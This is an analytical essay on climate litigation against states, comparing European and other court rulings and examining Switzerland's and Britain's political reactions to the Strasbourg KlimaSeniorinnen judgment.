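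Some of the people a policy will affect have no vote. That is a good reason for a court to check whether the government has considered the policy's long-term effects at all. But it is a poor guide to how much people today must give up, because lacking a vote doesn't show how much a person is owed.

### Promises from earlier majorities

Eckes's more recent work relies less on who is missing from politics and more on what politicians have already agreed. *Multilayered Non-Majoritarianism* (Eckes 2026) calls courts "non-majoritarian institutions", meaning that voters do not elect them directly or indirectly and that they cannot claim to speak for a majority. It applies a similar label to treaties, which national parliaments ratify but no single parliament can amend afterwards. On this account, a judge who enforces the Convention holds the present majority to a commitment made by an earlier one.

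She argues that European courts at different levels strengthen one another. Irish and German judges referred to the Dutch ruling in *Urgenda*, the Strasbourg judges agreed with the German ones about carbon budgets, and national judges now cite *KlimaSeniorinnen*. That makes each ruling easier to defend among lawyers, but it would not persuade Waldron's losing citizen, who had no more say in choosing foreign judges than in choosing her own.

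Eckes has a better answer for that citizen. She writes that courts have demanded no more climate protection than governments and legislatures had already agreed to. If so, the citizen's own representatives made the promise. But this depends heavily on what counts as agreement. Eckes concedes in her 2021 article that governments, not parliaments, usually make the grander commitments at climate summits, and that these are often non-binding and have weak democratic credentials. A target that a minister announced abroad therefore supports her answer less well than one that parliament enacted after a debate.

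She also expects the position to change as countries use up their carbon budgets. Courts may have to intervene more forcefully and order more concrete measures, which she thinks would make them increasingly "counter-majoritarian". They would then need to base their authority on something other than earlier promises.

According to Eckes, claimants had won at least seven general emissions cases in European national courts by the end of March 2025, some only in part, and had lost nine.

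### Rulings against the state

In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the *Urgenda* order requiring the state to cut emissions to at least 25% below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. It held that Articles 2 and 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights required the Netherlands to do its part against dangerous climate change. The 25% figure was the bottom of the IPCC's 25 to 40% range for developed countries, which states had repeatedly endorsed at climate conferences. The Dutch government had aimed for 30% until 2011.

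The Dutch judges had unusually clear authority to apply the Convention. They may not test statutes against the Dutch constitution, but that constitution lets people rely on binding treaty rights in court, even against national law (Eckes, *Climate Constitutionalisation in Europe*, 2025). The state objected that the order amounted to a command to legislate. The Supreme Court replied that emissions policy belonged to government and parliament, which had wide discretion, but that courts decided whether they had stayed within the law. The order set the result and let the state choose the measures. The judges showed restraint by choosing the lowest figure in the range, but they still needed a legal reason to hold the state to that range, and they found it mostly in non-binding statements.

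In *Neubauer*, decided in March 2021, the German judges avoided setting a figure for emissions cuts. They reviewed a 2019 statute that required a 55% cut by 2030 but gave no adequate path after that. They objected that the statute let the country use up so much of its carbon budget before 2030 that people would later face drastic limits on their freedom, since almost everything they do causes emissions. They did not find that Germany was failing in its duty to protect people from climate change. They gave the legislature until the end of 2022 to set out how cuts would continue after 2030.

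This reasoning partly solves the difficulty with Ely's theory. The successful claimants were living people, many of them young, who complained about their own freedom in the 2030s and beyond. By protecting them, the court also protected people not yet born, without guessing what those people would want. The judges took the temperature goal from the statute and the carbon budget from a government advisory council. As Eicke acknowledged, they also had an express constitutional text to apply, Article 20a of the Basic Law.

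In *Klimaatzaak*, decided in November 2023, the Brussels Court of Appeal went further than the German judges. An association and some 58,000 people had sued Belgium's federal government and its three regions under the Convention and the Civil Code. The court found the federal government, Flanders and the Brussels region at fault, but not Wallonia. It ordered those three governments to do their part in cutting Belgium's emissions by at least 55% from 1990 levels by 2030. According to Lavrysen and colleagues, the court reasoned that the separation of powers allowed it to impose only the minimum on which there was both scientific and political consensus. It left the governments to choose the measures and divide the effort among themselves. It postponed a decision on the claimants' request for a penalty, which Belga's *Belgium, Flanders and Brussels condemned for inadequate climate policy* put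 at one million euros a month.

Eckes finds a flaw in how the court reached its minimum. The court started from a 50% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C, although the Dutch, German and Strasbourg judges had all assumed about 67%, and it said science showed that the lower figure was not unreasonable. In her 2025 article, she objects that science can show what emissions path gives a 50% chance, but not whether people should accept those odds. She is right, and her point also counts against the idea that judges can stay out of politics by ordering only the minimum, because the Brussels judges still decided how much risk Belgians should bear when they chose the least demanding option.

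The Flemish government took the case to Belgium's highest court, the Court of Cassation, in April 2024. In May 2026 the judgment was still pending, and Lavrysen and colleagues expected it that autumn. Meanwhile, Belgium's official climate plan remained far below the court's figure, and in autumn 2026 Klimaatzaak complained on its campaign page, *ALL RISE. Van arrest naar actie*, that the governments were not carrying out the ruling. In October 2025 another Brussels court prescribed a means rather than just an aim when it ordered a temporary stop to building on plots larger than half a hectare in the capital. The stop was to last until the region revised its zoning plan, or until the end of 2026 at the latest. The region appealed.

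In January 2026, the District Court of The Hague gave the Dutch state eighteen months to set absolute emissions targets for the whole economy, in a case that Greenpeace brought on behalf of people on Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean. The state appealed and asked to suspend the order in the meantime. On 24 November, the Court of Appeal largely refused (Gore-Langton, 2026). It exempted only aviation and shipping, because Greenpeace had never asked for targets for those sectors (Dagblad010, 2026). It is harder to argue that the District Court's order leaves lawmaking to parliament than it was in *Urgenda*, because binding national targets normally require legislation.

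### Rulings for the state

Under the American political question doctrine, federal judges dismiss a case if the Constitution commits the matter to Congress or the president, if there is no legal standard for resolving it, or if they would first have to make a policy choice that isn't theirs to make. The Supreme Court set out these and other signs in *Baker* before holding that the challenge to Tennessee's districts did not raise a political question. In *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019), it held by five votes to four that federal courts could not decide when politicians had gone too far in drawing districts to favour their own party. The majority accepted that the practice could produce unjust results, but found no standard for judging it. Ely's theory would seem to support judicial intervention there more strongly than almost anywhere else, so *Rucho* suggests how hard it is to turn a complaint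 about unfair politics into a legal test.

*Rucho* influenced the decision in *Juliana* seven months later. Twenty-one young Americans claimed a constitutional right to a climate that can sustain human life, and asked for a court order requiring the government to plan a phase-out of fossil fuel emissions. Two of the three appeal judges accepted that climate change was harming some of them and that government policy might well be a substantial cause, but dismissed the case because they thought no court could design or supervise such a plan. Formally, they relied on the rule that a claimant must seek something a court can provide, rather than on the political question doctrine, but they acknowledged that the two overlap.

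Judge Josephine Staton wrote in dissent that the government was behaving as if an asteroid were heading for Earth and it had decided to shut down the country's only defences. In her view, the Constitution does not allow the government to destroy the nation, and judges had shown by desegregating schools that they could oversee long, complicated reforms. The comparison is imperfect because the Constitution expressly guarantees equal protection, and judges could easily recognise a segregated school. No such text supports her principle that the nation must survive, and the principle covers only the most extreme dangers. For those dangers, though, it is hard to rebut, because the majority's position implies that no court could act even if the government knowingly allowed the country to perish.

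The young people later narrowed their claim to little more than a declaration that the government was violating their rights. The appeals court again ordered the case dismissed in 2024, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2025.

In Spain, Greenpeace and other groups challenged a national plan to cut emissions by 23% by 2030 and asked for a cut of at least 55%. The Supreme Court rejected the claim in 2023. Spain had followed European Union law, which sets a collective target and divides it among member states, and the judges thought a higher figure for one country would interfere with that division. Eckes reports similar reasoning from the Czech Supreme Administrative Court, while a court in Rome declared a claim inadmissible. She thinks these courts were wrong, because EU law sets a minimum and lets any state do more. That answers the argument that EU law forbids a stricter target,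 but a judge who orders one must still explain why the country is legally required to meet it.

In early 2025, after the Strasbourg Court's judgment in *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the highest courts of Sweden and Finland ruled on climate cases against the state. In the Swedish case, *Aurora*, a group of young people asked the courts to find that Sweden was doing too little about climate change. The Supreme Court refused to admit the claim, relying on the Strasbourg Court's strict test for individuals. It left open the possibility that an association could sue, but added that courts cannot order parliament or the government to take specific climate measures. Finland's Supreme Administrative Court cited *KlimaSeniorinnen* to let several organisations challenge the government's failure to take extra measures under the national Climate Act, but dismissed their case because it found no breach of the Act.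 The Finnish ruling shows that a court can claim the right to decide and still leave the government considerable discretion.

### What separates the two groups

| Case | Law the claimants relied on | What they wanted | Target already accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Urgenda* | Convention rights, directly applicable | A fixed cut by 2020 | A range endorsed at climate conferences | Order to cut 25% |
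| *Neubauer* | Constitution | A stricter climate statute | Temperature goal in the statute | Order to plan beyond 2030 |
| *Klimaatzaak* | Convention rights and Civil Code | A fixed cut by 2030 | The EU's collective 55% | Order to cut 55%, under appeal |
| *Juliana* | General constitutional rights | A plan to phase out fossil fuel emissions | None in federal law | Dismissal |
| *Greenpeace v. Spain* | Convention rights, the Paris Agreement and EU law | A higher target | Spain's share under EU law | Dismissal |
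| *Aurora* | Convention rights | A finding that Sweden must do more | Net zero by 2045 | Claim inadmissible |
| Finnish climate case | Climate Act | Review of the failure to take extra measures | Carbon neutrality by 2035 | Hearing, then dismissal |
| *Pabai* | Negligence | Recognition of a duty of care | The government's own targets | Dismissal |

The claimants in *Juliana* and *Pabai* had the least to rely on, as neither American constitutional law nor Australian negligence law had a specific rule on protecting the environment. English judges rejected Plan B Earth's claim for a similar reason, as no Strasbourg judgment supported it at the time. But a suitable text isn't enough, since climate claims failed in Spain and Sweden, which are parties to the same Convention as the Netherlands, where one succeeded.

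The remedy matters too. The successful claims mostly left the choice of measures to politicians, while *Juliana* failed partly because the claimants wanted a judge to oversee the transformation of the US energy system. But they also lost when they later asked for less, and the Swedish claim failed before any judge had to consider a remedy in detail.

A target the state has accepted can help either side. It helps claimants when the state is missing it or has left some years uncovered. When claimants want a stricter one, as in Spain, the existing target becomes the government's best defence. A court needs more justification the further it goes beyond what the state has already accepted in law.

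*Klimaatzaak* goes further beyond a state's existing commitments than any other European ruling. It required a 55% emissions cut from Belgium, although the EU had promised that cut for the Union as a whole and EU law did not require it of Belgium alone. The Bonaire appeal raises the same issue. Greenpeace argues that a Dutch court can enforce the EU's 55% target against the Netherlands, while the state's lawyer argues that the target obliges a single member state only to make an effort.

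## What Switzerland did after the judgment

Judge Eicke predicted that a climate ruling from Strasbourg would distract governments without speeding anything up. Switzerland's response to KlimaSeniorinnen is a first test of that prediction. The Swiss parliament and government have responded to the judgment at length since April 2024, and the Committee of Ministers has reviewed the results three times.

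### "Judicial activism"

On 5 June 2024 the Council of States, the chamber of the Swiss parliament that represents the cantons, adopted a declaration against the judgment. The National Council, the larger chamber, adopted almost the same text a week later. Such declarations have no legal force, but both chambers used them to ask the Federal Council to defend parliament's view at the Council of Europe.

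The legal affairs committees that drafted the declarations put "judicial activism" in both titles. The senators were slightly more careful in the body of the Swiss Parliament's *Erklärung des Ständerates* (2024), writing that the Court had overstepped the limits of dynamic interpretation and so exposed itself to the reproach of "inappropriate and unacceptable judicial activism" (translated by International IDEA, 2024). They also warned that the Court was risking its own legitimacy. In the National Council, Simone Gianini of the liberal FDP accused the Court of judicial activism outright, according to The Swiss Times' *National Council sees Swiss democracy disregarded in climate ruling* (2024). The Social Democrat Min Li Marti replied that the only people engaging in activism were the members of parliament.

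In the most disputed passage, at the end of the declaration, the chambers wrote that Switzerland saw no reason to take further action on the judgment because its climate policy already met the requirements. Two senators proposed milder versions that kept the criticism of the Court but dropped the refusal to do more. One senator withdrew her version, and the Council of States chose the committee's text over the other by 26 votes to 17. Andrea Caroni, an FDP senator who was campaigning to restrain the Court, voted for the milder text, according to the Swiss Parliament's voting record. The chamber then voted 31 to 11 for the committee's text over no declaration.

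Supporters disagreed on whether the passage denied the Strasbourg Court's authority or accepted the judgment and disputed only what Switzerland still had to do. According to Flückiger, Gerber and Porcellana (2025) in *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik*, Beat Rieder, a Centre party senator, said it should show that the Court had no constitutional jurisdiction over climate protection. Philipp Bregy, a member of the same party who spoke for the committee in the National Council, said the word "further" implied that Switzerland had already complied.

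The National Council voted 111 to 72, with 10 abstentions. The party totals in the Swiss Parliament's *Erklärung des Nationalrates* (2024) show a split largely between right and left. All 65 members of the right-wing Swiss People's Party who voted were in favour, as were 23 members each from the FDP and the Centre group. All the Social Democrats and Greens who voted were against. In the Council of States, however, the committee's spokesman, Daniel Jositsch, was a Social Democrat who voted for the committee's text.

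### Direct democracy and its limits

Jositsch argued that an international court must not bypass the separation of powers and prescribe a country's climate policy. He thought Switzerland had already done what was politically possible. After voters rejected the revised CO2 Act in 2021, parliament had written laws that could survive a popular vote. To show that no gap remained, the two chambers cited the Climate Act, which voters approved in 2023, and a new revision of the CO2 Act. Parliament passed that revision, which sets targets and measures up to 2030, on 15 March 2024.

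This argument is better than the language about activism suggests. In a country where citizens can force a vote on almost any federal law, voters may reject a stricter bill, as they did in 2021. Politicians who know the voters may therefore protect the climate better by asking for less. Bregy added that the Court had overridden Switzerland's Supreme Court and tried to create a human right to a healthy environment that the Convention did not contain. The business federation economiesuisse complained that people were increasingly using courts for political influence, and urged parliament to reject a separate bill on collective lawsuits.

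Bregy's complaint that the Court had ignored the new laws was weaker. The association's lawyer explained in a summary for KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz (2024) that the judges had considered the vote on the Climate Act. They could not have considered the targets for 2025 to 2030, because Parliament passed those thirty days after the judges adopted the judgment, and the gap they found was real.

Opponents of the declaration also invoked the separation of powers. Beat Flach, a Green Liberal, said it was why parliament should respect a court's ruling. Swiss judges must apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution, so he saw Strasbourg as the only place to bring this kind of complaint. Carlo Sommaruga, a Social Democratic senator, thought telling judges to change their case law was a mark of illiberal states. He also pointed out that the Court had not told Switzerland how to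 comply.

Swiss legal scholars have challenged the idea that direct democracy makes the Court unnecessary. The Swiss courts had told the women to use political means, which include the popular initiative. The legal scholar Boillet asks how effectively an initiative can compel parliament to pass ambitious climate laws. Campaigners need 100,000 signatures within eighteen months, and then a majority of both voters and cantons. A successful initiative only amends the constitution, so parliament must still write the legislation, and no Swiss court can strike it down for falling short.

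Despite these limits, a popular initiative can lead to legislation without passing. The Climate Act began as parliament's counter-proposal to an initiative to protect the glaciers. The organisers withdrew their initiative on condition that the Act took effect. Direct democracy therefore produced the most important Swiss climate law of the decade, though voters had also used it to reject that law's predecessor.

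In *Separation of Powers and KlimaSeniorinnen*, Charlotte Blattner (2025), another Swiss legal scholar, calls the People's Party's accusation of overreach predictable. A commentary published by Columbia Law School repeats the defence that the judgment is largely orthodox, calling it "not all that revolutionary" in what it demands of a state. This defence helps against the claim that the judges dictated Swiss policy, but it is a weaker answer to Jositsch, because even a familiar duty can require more than voters will accept.

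The Council of Europe has since sided symbolically with the association by giving the women its Prize for Democratic Innovation (Ziegler, 2026, *Elderly Swiss women win European prize for landmark climate case*).

### The government's answer, and the campaign to restrain the Court

The Federal Council announced its position on 28 August 2024, and slides by KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz quote the main points. The government said that Switzerland met the judgment's requirements on climate policy, opposed extending associations' right of complaint to climate matters, and criticised the Court's wide interpretation of the Convention. Its report to the Committee of Ministers also said that Switzerland already complied. This position left the second violation, of the right of access to a court, without a new legal remedy. The government could reply that Swiss courts apply the Convention directly and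 do not need a statute to hear an association.

The People's Party wanted to go much further. It had called the judgment scandalous and demanded that Switzerland leave the Council of Europe. In September 2024 its members put motions to both chambers to withdraw from the Convention. The National Council rejected its motion on 24 September, and the Council of States rejected the other the next day by 37 votes to 6, with one abstention (Bluewin, *Switzerland does not denounce the European Convention on Human Rights*, 2024). Most of the politicians who had accused the Court of exceeding its role still wanted Switzerland to remain under its jurisdiction.

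Caroni's more moderate motion called for Switzerland to work with other states to recall the Court to its core task. In his view, the Court should not admit complaints that associations bring for a cause, or restrict states' discretion through far-reaching interpretations. He suggested negotiating a binding protocol to the Convention. According to The Swiss Times' *Human Rights Court should stick to its core task* (2024), the Federal Council recommended accepting the motion, and the Council of States did so by 32 votes to 12 on the day it voted to stay in the Convention. The motion then went to the National Council, which had it on the agenda for 5 May 2025 (Swiss Parliament, 2025).

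In a report on the parliamentary session, FDP (2024) describes the Court's core task as protecting individuals from encroachments by the state. If that were its whole task, the Court could rarely rule on state inaction of any kind, whether the danger came from climate change or a neighbouring factory. A protocol limiting the Court to that task could undo decades of case law on positive obligations. Switzerland cannot adopt such a protocol alone, because other states must agree to any change in the Court's powers.

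### Three reviews in Strasbourg

The Committee of Ministers first examined the case in March 2025. In its decision of 6 March, *H46-30 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (Council of Europe, 2025), it noted that Switzerland had paid the association's costs on time and that the revised CO2 Act, in force since 1 January, had filled gaps in the law. But it wanted evidence that Swiss policy rested on a quantified limit on national emissions, "through a carbon budget or otherwise". It also asked about monitoring and about how Swiss courts were treating climate cases brought by associations.

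Switzerland's reply in June included information on its share of the world's remaining carbon budget. On 17 September 2025 the Committee accepted most of what it had received. It "strongly welcomed" the new legal framework and noted that Switzerland had quantified its future emissions "by a method of its choice" (Council of Europe, *H46-37 Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*, 2025). It also ended its examination of how Switzerland was adapting to heat and how it informed and consulted the public, neither of which had been part of the violation.

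The Committee kept the case open on two main points. It wanted to know whether the domestic courts had the means and procedures to hear climate cases, and it stressed that Switzerland had to carry out its climate policy effectively and update it. It also invited Switzerland to "consider the opportunity" of creating an independent body, like the climate councils in other European countries, to monitor climate policy and make recommendations to politicians. This wording did not require Switzerland to create one.

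But six weeks later, on 30 October 2025, Reto Burkard, who heads the climate division of the federal environment office, told a conference in Bern that Switzerland would miss its 2030 targets, "and massively so". KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz translated a newspaper report of his remarks for the Committee in its *Fourth communication in accordance with Rule 9* (2026). The government planned to achieve a third of its cuts by paying for reductions abroad, which required certificates for 34 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. It had obtained certificates for 13,649 tonnes, or about 0.04%, from projects in Thailand and Ghana.

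Burkard blamed parliament, which had chosen the measures despite warnings that the domestic ones would not be enough. He said hardly anyone in federal politics was interested in the climate at the moment. He had lost interest in additional targets and wanted measures with a real chance of getting through parliament. The KlimaSeniorinnen judgment is strongest on targets. A government that has adopted them can still fall short on measures, where the Court gave it wide discretion.

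On 30 September 2026 the Federal Council told the Committee that it would not create a climate council. According to Greenpeace Schweiz's *Klima-Urteil* (2026), the Federal Council offered that it and the environment minister would meet regularly with scientists from ProClim, an existing research network. It would also consider whether the CO2 Act needed more precise rules on monitoring after 2030. Greenpeace, which supported the women's case, also reports an objection from the association's lawyer, Cordelia Bähr. She argued that a climate council's job was to review policy independently and continuously, not simply to supply more knowledge. The objection is fair, because a minister can meet scientists regularly and still ignore their advice without the public knowing.

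*Death by a Thousand Cuts* (Boillet and Blattner 2026) describes the refusal as part of a pattern of resistance that began as soon as the Court delivered its judgment. That description fits parliament's declaration better than the government's conduct as a whole, since the Federal Council kept reporting to the Committee and supplied much of what it asked for. But the government has repeatedly stopped short of measures that would give outsiders power over climate policy, first associations' right to sue and then the climate council.

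The Committee published its latest decision on 4 December 2026. It asked Switzerland to clarify how it intended to comply and set the next review for December 2027 at the latest (Blick, *Aînées pour le climat*, 2026). *Council of Europe wants Switzerland to act on ECHR climate ruling* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the Committee saw "certain risks" that Switzerland would not fully meet its 2030 targets. Switzerland must explain how it intends to reach them, including any corrective measures it plans. The Committee also welcomed an outside review of climate policy that the Swiss government had commissioned (Ticinonews, *Il Consiglio d'Europa sollecita Berna dopo la condanna della CEDU*, 2026). The campaigners add that Switzerland has to explain how it will monitor its policy without a climate council (Greenpeace Schweiz, *KlimaSeniorinnen-Urteil*, 2026).

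The phrase "certain risks" understates the problem, since Switzerland's own climate chief expects the country to miss the target massively. The Committee has a stronger power, which is to ask the Court, by a two-thirds majority, to rule that a state has failed to comply. It did this over the jailing of government critics in Azerbaijan and Turkey. Its diplomats seem very unlikely to use that power against a country for declining to set up an advisory body.

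### What the ruling changed

Switzerland had decided on the main laws in its legal framework before the Court ruled, although they came into force afterwards. The Committee therefore gave the judgment too much credit when it wrote in September 2025 that Switzerland had adopted the framework "following the Court's judgment".

| Change | When Switzerland decided | Likely effect of the judgment |
|---|---|---|
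| Net zero by 2050, with targets from 2031 | Popular vote, June 2023 | None |
| Targets and measures up to 2030 | Parliament, 15 March 2024 | None on the Act itself |
| Act on secure electricity supply | Parliament in 2023, popular vote in June 2024 | None on its content |
| Figure for future national emissions | Reports to the Committee, 2024 to 2025 | Strong |
| Information for Swiss courts on the judgment | After April 2024 | Strong |
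| Outside review of climate policy | By December 2026 | Plausible |
| Regular meetings with ProClim | Offer of September 2026 | Strong |

The lawsuit may still have had some influence before the judgment. The Grand Chamber heard the case in March 2023, the Swiss press covered it widely, and members of parliament working on the CO2 Act knew that a ruling was coming. But parliament also had a reason to act that was unrelated to the lawsuit, since the old law was due to expire at the end of 2024. Without evidence that the case changed anyone's vote, it is safer to conclude that Switzerland would have closed the gap anyway.

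The changes the judgment probably caused are mostly procedural. Officials had to calculate a figure they had previously said nobody knew how to calculate, and the government now has to explain its progress to 45 other states. These changes have not visibly reduced emissions. They may make a later failure harder to hide, which could help Swiss campaigners and opposition parties, though newspapers had reported Burkard's warning before the association sent it to Strasbourg.

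The effect on access to the courts is also uncertain. The association lists one relevant decision, of 17 December 2025, in which a court in the canton of Zug agreed to hear a climate claim against the cement company Holcim. Because individuals brought that claim against a private company, the decision does not show whether a Swiss court would now hear an association's claim against the government.

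There is little sign that the ruling distracted Switzerland from making climate law. Both chambers spent time on the declarations, with more than a hundred contributions in the National Council, and officials have had to prepare several reports. But the revised CO2 Act came into force as planned, and voters approved the electricity law in June 2024, two months after the judgment and in the week between the two chambers' votes on the declarations. Burkard, who complained that politicians lacked interest in the climate, did not object to the time they spent on the court case.

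The evidence for a political backlash is stronger. The judgment led both chambers to criticise the Strasbourg Court formally and gave the People's Party a new reason to demand withdrawal. More importantly, it led the FDP, much of the Centre and the government to support a proposal to limit the Court's role. However, the backlash was mostly against the Court. The association also lists cuts to the subsidy programme for buildings and reduced support for electric cars, but it does not link them to the judgment, and a government looking for savings might have made them anyway.

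The missed targets do not show that the ruling did harm either. Switzerland had also narrowly missed its 2020 target, with a cut of 19%. We cannot observe whether it would now be closer to its 2030 target if the women had lost, and comparisons with countries that faced no such ruling help little because few of them are similar to Switzerland. Swiss voters, but not Swiss courts, can overturn most federal laws, so a foreign judgment on climate policy probably has less domestic support there than in Germany or the Netherlands.

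A single case can still rule out the more extreme predictions. Switzerland did not leave the Convention, lawmaking did not stop, and a binding judgment did not make a reluctant state ambitious within two and a half years. The case is weaker evidence about climate rulings in general, partly because some effects may appear outside Switzerland. In its August 2024 reply to the Federal Council, KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz pointed to new lawsuits in Finland and Germany that relied on the judgment, and to questions the Court had put to Austria. Counting only Swiss emissions would miss any change those cases produced.

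### A carbon budget, or a forecast?

The Court had faulted Switzerland for setting no carbon budget or equivalent figure. By September 2025 the Committee of Ministers had stopped pressing for one. According to the association, the Committee said the issues were too complex for it to decide how to calculate a national budget. It accepted the figure Switzerland had produced by its own method.

The association objects that this figure is a projection of emissions under an unchanged policy. It shows how much of the world's remaining budget Switzerland intends to use, not how much it is entitled to. A hypothetical country that emits 40 million tonnes a year will emit 500 million tonnes in total if it cuts to zero in a straight line over 25 years, and a billion if it takes 50. Either plan yields a precise figure, so a government can meet the requirement to quantify its emissions just by adding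 up the emissions it already planned.

Parliament had in effect offered this solution from the start. In the June 2024 declarations, both chambers noted that the Paris Agreement does not require national carbon budgets, but that Switzerland could derive one from its existing targets. It could, but such a budget cannot show whether the targets are strict enough, which was the main reason for wanting one.

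The Committee had good reasons to avoid choosing the figure itself. It consists of diplomats, and a fair share depends on contested choices, such as whether rich countries should do more because they have emitted more in the past. The judgment also allowed an equivalent to a carbon budget and left the remedy to Switzerland. Imposing a number would have confirmed much of what Eicke and the Swiss parliament said about Strasbourg taking over national policy. Passing the technical work to an independent Swiss body was sensible because experts appointed under Swiss law could examine the figure and Swiss politicians could answer them in public.

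That arrangement depended on the body existing, but the Federal Council refused to create it. The Committee has instead relied on the government to assess itself, helped by an outside review that the government commissioned. The Committee also used more deferential wording than the Court. In September 2025 it referred to the "wide margin of appreciation" that states have in climate policy, although the Court had given them only a narrow margin in setting targets.

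Accepting the Swiss figure was therefore defensible in 2025, but it now looks more like a retreat. The Committee could partly reverse this without calculating anything itself. It could ask Switzerland to publish the share of the world's remaining emissions that its plan would use, to state which principle of fairness makes that share acceptable, and to let scientists the government did not choose comment on the answer. Switzerland would still make the decision, but it would have to defend it as a choice about its fair share instead of presenting it as a forecast.

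## The objection in British politics and law

The United Kingdom was not a party to KlimaSeniorinnen, but British politicians attacked the ruling on the day it came out, and some commentators treated it as a reason to leave the Convention. Jonathan Sumption, a historian and former judge of the UK Supreme Court, gave the fullest version of their argument. In *The Times* that April, he wrote that the Strasbourg Court had made its boldest intrusion yet into democratic politics.

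### Lord Sumption's case for compromise

Sumption accepts that climate change is real and needs urgent action worldwide. But he argues that governments must also consider people who have built their lives around plentiful energy, need to heat their homes and get to work, and often have little money to spare. Suppose campaigners want to end the use of gas boilers by 2030, which many households could not afford. Parliament can choose 2037 instead, exempt the poorest households and subsidise the rest, while a judge can usually decide only whether the law requires the 2030 deadline.

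Sumption had prepared this argument in the BBC's Reith Lectures of 2019. According to Ekins's *Representative Politics and the Limits of Law* (2019), the second lecture defends the political process "with all its imperfections" as a source of legitimacy that law cannot match. Sumption contrasted this process with litigation, which he called a zero-sum game. Spano (2020), then a judge of the Strasbourg Court, quoted that phrase in a lecture answering him. In the third lecture, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The Reith Lectures* (2019), Sumption said that voters can in principle overturn any right, however fundamental.

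Defenders of the judgment reply that the Court made the same points about trade-offs and therefore left the choice of measures to each state. This reply is good on measures but weaker on targets and dates, where the Court gave states little discretion. A later date is the most obvious concession a government can offer to people who cannot afford a new boiler, and Sumption thinks elected politicians should be free to offer it.

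Eckes (2025), in *Strengthening democracy beyond majoritarianism*, questions his picture of democracy instead. She argues that a healthy democracy also needs participation and informed debate, and that the Court strengthened these by letting associations bring cases and by making governments quantify their fair share of emissions. The argument about quantification is persuasive, since voters can hardly weigh a compromise without knowing its size. The argument about associations is harder to defend because, as Eckes acknowledges, an association may represent people who do not know about the case or do not agree with it. A member of parliament may also represent such people, but has been elected to do so.

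### A hearing at Westminster

On 22 May 2024 Sumption put his case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both houses of Parliament. Its transcript, *The European Court of Human Rights and climate change* (2024), also records two opponents: Jessica Simor, who had acted for the Swiss women, and Nikki Reisch, who directed the climate programme at the Center for International Environmental Law, a campaigning organisation.

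Sumption told the committee that the Court had given a polycentric problem "a unicentric answer". He said that governments needed public support for climate measures, and noted that voters in Britain, France and the Netherlands had turned against them. He also argued that the Court had violated the rule of law, which requires people and public authorities to know the law in advance. In his view, the judges had stretched an article about privacy in a direction they found desirable, then declared that Switzerland had been breaching it for years.

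Simor answered that Switzerland had conceded more than critics admitted. It had accepted before the Court that its international commitments helped to show what Article 8 required, and it said that it wanted to meet them. Sumption replied that Switzerland had never conceded that individuals could enforce those commitments as a human right. He was right, and it is fair to complain that the ruling took Switzerland by surprise. But the Court awarded only costs, so in practice the new reading of Article 8 mostly affected what Switzerland had to do next.

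His account of Article 8 was less accurate. When the chair, Joanna Cherry, asked whether the Court had already used the article to protect health, he said it had done so in other fields but not in environmental protection. The Court had found Spain in breach of Article 8 in 1994 over a waste-treatment plant close to people's homes, and many similar cases followed. The article had therefore covered more than privacy for thirty years, though he could still object, as Eicke did, to extending it from one plant to a national economy.

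The witnesses also disagreed about Britain's position. Simor said the Climate Change Act 2008 already did everything the Strasbourg judges had listed in paragraph 550. The Act requires a carbon budget for each five-year period and a report on how the government will meet it, and claimants can challenge that report in court. She thought the judgment helped Britain, because a rich country that does too little leaves others with the burden.

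Sumption replied that the British Act had the same flaw as the Swiss one because it set a binding target for 2050 but left the methods to later regulations. He also read paragraphs 538 and 539 as requiring a compulsory licensing scheme for activities that emit greenhouse gases. Simor's argument was stronger. Paragraph 538 restates duties from the Court's older environmental cases, and the British budgets cover the years before 2050, where the Swiss law had a gap. But Sumption was right that the judges had criticised Switzerland for delaying its measures, so a British government with budgets but no credible plan might also lose. Simor had already said that such a government would be "acting contrary to the will of elected representatives", as quoted in Carbon Brief's *Strasbourg court's Swiss climate ruling could have global impact, say experts*.

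### Ministers, newspapers and a British dissenter

The first political reactions were less careful. On 9 April 2024 Claire Coutinho, the Conservative energy secretary, said that the decision concerned her and that elected politicians were best placed to make such choices. The European Conservative (2024) reported that she was leading a backlash among Conservative MPs, and remarked that her party was as committed to net zero as the judges were. She and the Court broadly agreed on the aim, so her objection was about who should decide.

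Exchange Chambers' *The 'activist' court* quotes a statement by Robert Jenrick, a former immigration minister, complaining of the judges' "expansionist doctrine". In the Daily Express' *'BONKERS' RULING PROVES WHY UK SHOULD QUIT EURO COURT* (2024), the Conservative MP Tom Hunt compared the issue to Brexit, saying that both were about whether a foreign court or organisation should override national democracy. Two days later, Ekins wrote that the judgment would rightly reopen the British debate about membership of the Convention.

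Judge Eicke's dissent was useful to these critics because he was British and had heard the case. Eckes cites a *Daily Mail* headline of 12 April that reported his warning that the Court had gone beyond its "legitimate and permissible" remit. But Eicke agreed with part of the ruling. He argued for a more restrained Court, and a country that leaves gives up trying to bring that about.

Sumption used the dissent more selectively. He agreed with Eicke about the limits of evolutive interpretation and about the Swiss referendum. He thought the majority had treated the referendum itself as a violation. Reisch replied that voters had rejected only one set of measures. Sumption had some sympathy for Eicke's view on standing but thought the point unimportant.

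### Climate or migration?

By late 2026 the two main parties of the British right both wanted to leave the Convention. In an opinion piece against withdrawal, *The Conservatives have followed Reform UK*, Jones (2026) notes that Reform UK had made the pledge first and blames the exploitation of racist attitudes. *UK Conservative leader says party is reviving* (Associated Press, 2026) describes Reform as an anti-immigration party that had trounced the Conservatives in local elections. Jenrick had joined Reform in January.

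On 27 November 2026 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, announced a "candidate covenant" that anyone who wants to stand for the party at the next election must sign. Self (2026), in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign 'covenant' on leaving ECHR*, reports that its two specific requirements are support for leaving the Convention and support for repealing the Climate Change Act, including its target of net zero by 2050. Badenoch said the country needed to do something about climate change but net zero was a slogan, not a plan.

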